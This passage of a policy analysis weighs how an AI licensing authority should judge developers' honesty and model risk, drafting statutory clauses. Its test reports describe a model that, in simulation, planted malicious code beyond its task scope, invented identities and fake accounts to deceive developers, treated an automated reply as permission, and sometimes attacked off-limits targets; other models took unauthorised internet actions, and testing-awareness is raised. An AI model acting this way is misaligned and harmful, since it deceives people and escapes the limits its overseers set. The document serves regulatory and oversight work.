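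Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for one of its models, Haiku 5.5, while METR calculated 1.9 using the company's own index of tests. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Both figures were honest, but a licensing authority whose form covered only released models would have missed part of the acceleration.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's own safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had apparently already crossed that threshold. If a licence required a speed-up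 below twofold, an honest developer could not be sure whether it qualified.

For the public version of the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but he thought publishing the details would help competitors go faster. METR's researchers had still seen the evidence. A licensing authority could likewise have enough information to make a decision but be unable to show the public all its reasons.

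Outside reviewers can also test a developer's reasoning without measuring anything. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Its criticisms of the company's survey of how staff used the model included the sample size and framing. METR expected Anthropic to revise the published version. An authority limited to checking honesty would have had no reason to object, because an argument can be weak without containing a false statement.

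### The British test of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September to see whether the model would attack targets outside the scope of its task (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The researchers worked in a simulation, so no real system was at risk, and the classifiers meant to block cyberattacks were switched off.

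In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The institute then rewrote the instructions to limit the task to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

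The test showed that Astra could carry out this kind of attack without being asked, and that it did so more often than two earlier models under the same conditions. It does not show how often the released product would do so. The released version has classifiers designed to block such attacks, and the test did not measure how well they work. If nothing else changed, the rate would fall from 29.2 per cent to about 0.3 per cent if the classifiers stopped 99 per cent of the attacks, and to 14.6 per cent if they stopped half. Most customers would also give the model quite different tasks. AISI's main caveat was that models may behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

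A test without safeguards may be a better guide to what could happen inside OpenAI than to what could happen after release. The model that entered the Medicare portal was also running without all the safeguards the company puts on its public products. A licensing authority could therefore use such a test to decide how securely a developer must run its experiments, but it would need another test, with the safeguards on, before deciding whether to allow release.

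Another simulation had the opposite result. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, cites 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can behave better on most tasks and worse in one situation. But an applicant free to choose which result to submit could make Astra look safer or more dangerous than its predecessor.

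### What public testers can find, and what they miss

Government testers can discover faults that a developer has missed. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new security weaknesses. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker, but when they added a technique for hijacking AI agents, their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI could not have declared these weaknesses in an application, because it didn't know about them. The centre had early access to the product but tested its security after release, so even a capable authority might have found the problem too late to refuse a licence.

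A newer British test shows how hard it is to predict what models will be able to do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break the network's defences. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

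The institute listed many reasons for caution. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one of Windows' standard protections was off. A mistake in the network's router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's admission that the models started from "a position of assumed compromise". The test is still good evidence that the Astra models are much better at this work than GPT-5.6 Sol, but weaker evidence that they could break into a well-defended company from outside.

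The failed prediction raises doubts about training licences in particular. Specialists who test these models for a living could not foresee what would happen in the next few months, so an authority would struggle to judge a model before its developer had trained it, and the developer's own forecast might be no better.

Public testers can cause incidents too. In August AISI reported on an exercise that compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them 122 times. Some models took unauthorised actions on the real internet. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that no model had escaped, because it had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the classifiers. The institute accepted that its own choices had partly enabled what happened. An authority that runs dangerous tests therefore needs the same security as the developers it supervises.

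Testers are better at checking for dangers they have already seen than at finding new ones. AISI regards finding new kinds of failure as an unsolved problem. It based the Astra test partly on earlier incidents, and Anthropic added tests for reckless behaviour after its models had attacked real companies.

Suppose that, in the formal model, the developers of four of the ten dangerous AI models don't know about the danger. Of the other six developers, three report it and three lie, and the detection rates are the same as before. The integrity-only rule still grants 8.5 dangerous licences. Merits review based only on the companies' documents misses all four unknown dangers and grants 7, compared with 4.2 in the original example. If the authority also runs its own tests and these detect 30 per cent of the unknown dangers, the total falls to 5.8. Merits review alone then beats the integrity-only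 rule if one dangerous licence does more harm than about 3.3 wrongful refusals, compared with 6 without the tests. The tests might also catch some liars, which would strengthen the case for testing.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes carry out a merits review of their own. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that at the end of September OpenAI announced it was holding back a version of Astra because it had failed the company's safety evaluations. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* identifies the version as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had found a risk through its own tests and decided it was too great. Under an integrity-only rule, it could have reported the failed tests and released the model anyway.

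The decision weakens the argument that nobody understands frontier models well enough to refuse one a license. If OpenAI's staff could make that decision from internal tests, officials with the same results and similar expertise might have made it too.

It is much weaker evidence that developers can be left to make these decisions alone. OpenAI acted days after Australia's prime minister publicly criticised it, and while it was preparing to send an executive to a parliamentary inquiry there. A company under less scrutiny, or closer to running out of money, might have released the model. Outsiders also rarely hear when a company sees a bad result, persuades itself that the test was at fault and goes ahead. Birchall's managers did this with their early test and happened to be right, but another company could do the same when the danger is real.

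## Drafting the rule for training and deployment licences

A developer that misses a bad result and one that hides it may send the authority identical applications. To refuse only the second, a licensing law has to define dishonesty precisely. The definition also has to work both for a model that nobody has trained yet and for one that is ready for release. The law could start with one sentence:

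> (1) The authority may refuse a licence if the applicant knowingly or recklessly made a false statement of material fact in its application.

"May" leaves the authority free to fine the applicant or order an audit instead. Most of the other terms need definitions.

### Which statements count

> (2) The statement must be made in writing, either in the application or in reply to a question from the authority. A forecast or opinion is false if the applicant did not hold it or misdescribed the evidence for it.

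The FCC's truthfulness rule covers only statements of fact. The commission explained in the Federal Register that it left out general rulemaking because people there argue about policy, and it did not want them to fight over one another's truthfulness. Likewise, an AI developer shouldn't lose its licence for exaggerating the cost of a proposed regulation in a public consultation.

The FCC also forbids deliberate spoken lies. This clause leaves them out because people often disagree afterwards about what an engineer said at a meeting. Officials who want to rely on an oral answer have to ask for it in writing, which delays them by a few days.

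Forecasts need their own test because a forecast can be wrong without being dishonest. If a developer's application predicts that its model won't be able to break into computer networks, but its managers left out a study in which its own researchers predicted the opposite, the managers misdescribed the evidence.

### What the applicant must have known

Suppose a manager signs a list of tests that leaves one out. She acts knowingly if she knows about the missing test. She is reckless if she suspects the list is incomplete and signs without asking. She is only negligent if it never occurs to her to ask, though a careful manager would have asked.

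The FCC's *Truthful Statements* (2002) proposed to prohibit negligent errors as well as deliberate lies. The final rule instead required written statements to have a reasonable basis, although the commission still expected it to apply to people who "intentionally or negligently" submit incorrect information. A rule this broad is tolerable when the regulator can respond to carelessness with a fine.

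Recklessness is a better standard for refusal than knowledge or negligence. Requiring knowledge would give a manager who suspects a problem a reason not to ask about it, while refusing licences for negligence could keep a safe model off the market because of a clerical mistake. Under the bill to ban superintelligence, company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. That is a much harsher penalty than refusing a licence.

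> (3) An applicant that carelessly makes a false statement must correct it, and the authority may fine the applicant if the error was serious.

### Omissions and materiality

> (4) Leaving out information counts as a false statement if a question required it, or if the omission makes another answer misleading.
>
> (5) A fact is material if a reasonable official should consider it when deciding the application, setting conditions or monitoring the model.

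The second half of subsection (4) covers answers that are true but misleading, such as one that gives only the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first half depends on good questions. A request for "all tests" would bring in thousands of log files, so the form should require a list of every test of named abilities, including tests the developer considers faulty, with a summary of the worst results. Birchall would then have to list its early test and explain the fault.

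Subsection (5) refers to the official's work because a but-for test, which treats a lie as material only if it changed the licensing decision, would excuse every lie about danger under an integrity-only rule. The FCC borrowed a definition of this kind, under which a fact is material if it is important enough to influence the person who receives it. An integrity-only law would also have to give the authority some work besides issuing licences, such as monitoring released models.

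### Whose knowledge is the company's

A company has no mind, so the rule must specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If only the knowledge of the person who signs the application counts, managers can appoint a signatory who knows very little. If every employee's knowledge counts, the authority could refuse a licence to a company with 5,000 staff because a junior engineer saw a result and didn't understand it.

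> (6) A company knows anything known to its directors or to anyone who signed the application, supplied an answer for it or led a team whose work it describes. The knowledge of a person who was deceiving the company does not count.

The exception protects a developer whose head of testing invents good results to keep his job. Managers could also use it as an excuse, so they should have to prove that he deceived them. Requiring each team leader to sign a statement about their part of the application would create a record of who knew what, though it would take some staff time and make lawyers much more cautious.

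The FCC's rule does not bind outside lawyers and engineers who file statements for a client. An AI law could adopt the same exemption but treat the developer as knowing anything an outside laboratory reported to it. The law would need a separate penalty for a laboratory that lied, because the developer might be the victim.

### Correction, proof and appeal

> (7) The authority must not refuse a licence because of a statement that the applicant corrected before learning that the authority doubted it. An applicant may correct an honest error at any time before the decision.

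Without this protection, a manager who regrets a lie has little reason to admit it. The protection has to end once officials raise their doubts, or applicants could lie safely and correct only the statements that officials questioned. The protection will appeal most to companies like Birchall, whose hidden result is harmless, because under merits review a company with a dangerous model might still lose its licence after telling the truth.

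> (8) The authority must prove that the statement was probably false, that it was material and that the applicant knew or was reckless. It must first send the applicant its evidence and consider the reply. It must give written reasons for a refusal, and the applicant may appeal to a court.

The authority should have to prove that an applicant lied, because an applicant can hardly prove that nobody in the company knew something. But the company holds most of the evidence, so if it has destroyed test records that the law required it to keep, the authority should be able to presume that they were unfavourable. Proving that a model is safe is a separate matter, and a legislature could put that burden on the developer.

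Under an older enforcement policy, the NRC may similarly offer a company a conference before taking serious enforcement action. In an AI case, the judge would sometimes have to hear evidence in private, since publishing the details of a pathogen test could help someone make the pathogen. The refusal should stand during an appeal, because a developer that could release the model in the meantime would gain most of what it wanted even if it lost. The court should have a deadline for deciding the appeal.

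### What happens when the deadline passes

The US securities regulator has 20 days before a registration of shares takes effect automatically. Automatic approval protects applicants from a slow authority, but a developer could exploit it by submitting more records than officials have time to read. Automatic refusal would let officials block a model they dislike by not acting on the application.

Suppose the authority has 100 applications and can finish only 60 in time, chosen at random. In the formal model, with both grounds for refusal, automatic approval of the other 40 would raise the number of dangerous licences from 3.15 to about 5.9. Automatic refusal would keep 36 safe models off the market. A court order avoids both results:

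> (9) The authority must decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, and may extend this once by 30 days if it asks for missing records. If it misses the deadline, a court must order a decision within 14 days.

This only works if the authority has enough staff to obey the order, and the money to pay them comes from the public budget or from application fees.

The clause's last sentence, "The authority must grant every other complete application", makes it an integrity-only rule. To have the authority check integrity before merits, the law would instead require it to decide whether the risk was acceptable whenever it found no reason to refuse under subsection (1).

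### What each licence can cover

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes permission to train a model, to release its weights and to offer access to it online. For training, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies should first have to notify the government of large training runs and later submit risk assessments, which could eventually lead to a system of advance approval. The assessments would probably include evidence of the model's expected abilities, details of the company's security, and plans for testing. A licensing law should also require developers to state their stopping conditions, meaning the events or test results that would make them pause.

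A deployment application can include results, and might take the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If an applicant reports that safeguards blocked 97 of 100 attempts at misuse and concludes that the model is safe enough, officials can check whether the applicant reported the figure honestly, but they would need merits review to decide whether the conclusion follows.

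The table shows what officials can check at each stage.

| Subject | Training application | Deployment application | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Planned total and the assumptions behind it | Measured total | Purchase records before training; chip logs afterwards |
| Dangerous abilities | Forecast, with results from earlier models | Results of the required tests | Repeat the tests on the finished model |
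| Security | Existing and planned defences | Defences in use and a list of breaches | Inspections and attempted break-ins |
| Stopping conditions | Events that would make the developer pause | Which of them occurred, and what the developer did | Training records |
| Safeguards | Design | Share of misuse attempts blocked | Attack the model with its safeguards on |

Computation is the easiest of these to state in numbers. A developer can estimate the total, C, by multiplying the number of chips (N), the seconds they run (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the average share of that speed it achieves (U):

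C = N × L × H × U.

Suppose a developer plans to run 50,000 chips for 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. If each chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second and works at 40 per cent of that speed, the run will use 4 × 10^26 operations. Before training, officials can check the number of chips and their peak speed against purchase records, but the length of the run and the percentage of peak speed achieved are forecasts. In its guidelines for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the reported figure, partly because developers may make them before training ends. It also expects developers to document their assumptions, so officials can check whether those were honest even when the forecast turns out to be wrong.

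Once training starts, officials no longer have to rely on the forecast. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would produce signed measurements of the computation in a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, which would confirm that the work took place. Neither method would by itself reveal a second run on chips the authority doesn't know about. To detect one, officials would need an inventory of large data centres and an account of how each had used its chips.

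### Why a training licence needs a duty to update

A training application that is accurate when the developer files it can be badly out of date two months later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically plan to test their models during training as well as before and after deployment. Tests during training produce results that the developer could not have included in the application.

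A developer may also discover that its security is worse than it believed. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it was also tightening its controls on network access after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests. If OpenAI had obtained a training licence in June, its application would have described security that the company no longer considered good enough by August.

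European law already requires some updating. about models with systemic risk, a developer must keep its technical documents current throughout the model's life, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Two weeks is a long time during a training run, so a licence could require more:

> (10) The holder of a training licence must tell the authority within two working days if a stopping condition occurs, if it discovers a security breach, or if it expects to exceed its declared computation by more than 30 per cent. It must also send the authority its test results every 30 days.

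The two-day limit comes from the NRC's rule. The monthly report covers results whose significance the developer has missed or chosen not to recognise. These reports take up engineers' time, and officials will have to read many that contain nothing important.

The integrity-only version of the clause has a weakness: a developer can abandon a stated safety plan and keep its licence if it reports the change honestly. Suppose a developer states that it will pause if its model copies itself to another computer. The model does so, and the developer promptly reports this and says it has decided to continue. If the developer intended to pause when it made the original statement, it has not lied, so the authority has no reason to revoke the licence.

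A legislature could make the developer's stopping conditions legally binding. The authority would then enforce a limit on risk, but developers would choose that limit themselves and would have a reason to choose conditions that were unlikely to occur. Under merits review, the authority could reject an application with weak conditions.

Licences that expire also help with enforcement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would perform a very large training run only with a digital licence from an authority. If the licence lasted a month and the developer failed to send its report, the authority could decline to renew it. But the authority, or anyone who stole its digital keys, could then stop a company's work. The system would also work only on chips that support it.

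### One application, three variants

Calloway, a third fictional company, applies for a licence to offer its model through a website. It used 4 × 10^26 operations for the main training run and another 1 × 10^26 to generate practice examples, most of which it threw away. The form requires total computation and the results of a safety test. In the test, people with no hacking experience try to use the model, with its safeguards on, to shut down a simulated electricity network.

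In the first variant, all 100 attempts on the network fail, but an engineer leaves the computation used to generate the practice examples out of the reported total because Calloway discarded most of them. The Commission's guidelines would count all of it, since the company had to generate the bad examples to find the good ones. The reported total is therefore 20 per cent too low. The guidelines' margin would allow this error, which is 25 per cent of the reported figure. A licensing law could keep that margin for training applications and reduce it to 10 per cent for deployment, when the developer has complete records. Calloway would then have to correct its figure, but it could still get a licence.

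The same mistake would matter more near the threshold. If Calloway had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and counted only 0.88 × 10^26, it would have thought a law with a threshold of 10^26 didn't apply to it, and it wouldn't have submitted an application for anyone to correct.

In the second variant, 40 of the 100 attempts shut the network down, and Calloway's managers knowingly leave the test out of the application. In the third, they report the test in full.

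| Variant | Integrity-only rule | Merits review alone | Integrity, then merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation understated by mistake | Licence after correction | Licence if the authority judges the model safe | Licence after correction, if the authority judges the model safe |
| Bad test hidden, and the authority finds out | Refusal | Refusal, or a licence with stronger safeguards | Refusal for dishonesty, or an audit followed by merits review |
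| Bad test hidden, and the authority doesn't find out | Licence | Licence unless reviewers discover the danger themselves | As under merits review alone |
| Severe risk fully disclosed | Licence | Refusal, or a licence with stronger safeguards | Refusal, or a licence with stronger safeguards |

A refusal in the second variant may not last long under the integrity-only rule, because Calloway can apply again, include the test, and get a licence for the same model. A legislature could make dishonest applicants wait six months before reapplying, which might give electricity companies time to improve their defences if the authority warned them. But after the wait, the authority would still have to license a model it knew to be dangerous.

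If the authority reviews only the merits, the lie has little effect once officials discover the test. Calloway could strengthen its safeguards, pass the review and face no penalty for hiding the first result. If the authority checks integrity first, it can refuse the application without deciding how closely the simulation resembles a real electricity network. It can also order an audit and judge the corrected application, which is the better choice if the model would be useful and Calloway can make it safe.

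Checking integrity first delays the review of risk. With Calloway's honest application, officials might spend six weeks comparing test records before considering a danger described on the first page. When an application discloses a serious risk, officials should be able to begin both reviews at the same time.

### Ways to defeat the clause

Applicants can most easily avoid making a false statement by not knowing the truth. Subsection (1) covers managers who suspect a danger and avoid asking about it, but not those who honestly never thought about it. The remedy is to require a fixed set of tests and refuse any application without them as incomplete. If the tests cost $2 million a model, 100 applicants would pay $200 million in total, or $20 million for each of the ten dangerous models. The list of tests would also become outdated as models acquired abilities that nobody had thought to test.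 Under an integrity-only rule, the authority could not refuse anyone because of the test results, even though the public would be paying for them.

The form could replace vague certificates, such as one stating that a developer's safeguards are "robust", with specific questions, such as how many of 500 scripted attempts at misuse succeeded. Developers would then concentrate on blocking those 500, so the authority should keep some of the scripts secret and replace them often. A form with only fixed questions would also miss any danger its drafters hadn't foreseen. To reduce this problem, the form could ask for the most serious danger that any employee has reported in writing. Officials can check the answer against the company's records, though some managers may respond by discouraging staff from writing things down.

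Officials could also abuse the clause by searching an honest but unpopular developer's application for mistakes that would justify refusing it. Subsections (1) and (5) give some protection, and a range of milder penalties gives more, because it is hard to justify refusal for an error that normally leads to a warning. The NRC usually assigns each violation a severity level, and its options include notices, fines, demands for information, and orders to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. If an AI authority published similar levels and its past decisions, a court could compare them. The drawback of milder penalties is that a deliberate liar will claim to have been careless, and a large company may treat a small fine as a business expense.

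A developer refused a licence might also transfer its model to a sister company and apply again. The law should therefore require every applicant to disclose earlier refusals involving the same owners, managers or weights, and let the authority treat companies under common control as one applicant. The bill to ban superintelligence goes much further and could bar individuals from working in the industry for ten years, according to Wilkins (2026), *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

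The sister company could argue that it had changed the model. In the EU, a company that modifies an existing model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The sister company could also use the refused model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The Commission's guidelines don't count the computation that trained the original model, so the smaller model might fall below the licensing threshold. A licensing law should attach the refusal to the model and to anything derived mainly from it, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders. An innocent buyer of a bankrupt developer would then inherit the refusal, and would need a way to clear the model by paying for an audit.

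All these remedies work better if someone can expose the lie. The law should therefore protect employees and contractors from dismissal or lawsuits when they report a missing test to the authority. Officials would have to spend time on mistaken and malicious reports, and some secrets might leak. Independent verifiers are slower and more expensive, but they don't depend on an employee being willing to come forward.

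Suppose an outside check of every application raised the share of lies that the authority detects from 50 to 80 per cent. If the authority could refuse a licence for either risk or dishonesty, the number of dangerous licences in the formal model would fall from 3.15 to 2.52 per 100 applications. If each check cost $1 million, preventing one dangerous licence would cost about $160 million. The authority should choose the verifier even if the developer pays, so that the developer can't pick a lenient one.

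### Lies that emerge after training or release

Refusing a licence works only before the developer acts. If the authority discovers a lie later, it needs other powers, and their usefulness depends on where the model is by then.

| Measure | After training, with the weights still private | After the public has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Can block release if the developer needs a deployment licence | Can block only later models |
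| Suspension | Stops further training and, if the law covers it, internal use | Stops the developer's own service but not the copies |
| Revocation | Ends permission to train, but the model still exists | Ends the developer's permission but does not recall the copies |
| Fine | Can remove the profit from lying | The same, if the company can pay |
| Prosecution | Punishes people who knowingly lied | The same |

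Revoking a training licence after training has finished achieves little, because the company still has the model, so the authority would also need power over the weights. Under the superintelligence bill, for example, the government could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. For most lies, ordering the company to lock the weights away until an audit is complete would be enough. It would be disproportionate to delete a model that cost $1 billion to train over a false statement that an audit might show to be harmless.

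Permission to release a model's weights should be separate from permission to offer the model online, because nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded. The authority could finish auditing an online model's records after its release, since the developer can switch the model off, but it should complete the audit before anyone publishes the weights. Companies that publish their weights would be at a disadvantage because they would wait longer than competitors that keep theirs private.

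The fine for lying must be large enough to deter developers even though some lies go undetected. Suppose lying would earn a developer $100 million and the authority catches half of all lies. If the developer keeps the profit even when caught, lying pays unless the fine is more than $200 million. If revocation takes the profit away, a fine of more than $100 million is enough. The authority can't rely on revocation to take away the profit once a model's weights have been released, so the law should also let a court confiscate it.

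Companies with few assets can ignore fines of that size, so prosecution may be the only threat that deters them. But prosecutors have to prove what a particular person knew, and they failed to convict Boeing's technical pilot. A criminal case can also take years, so the authority should be able to suspend a licence without waiting for the verdict.
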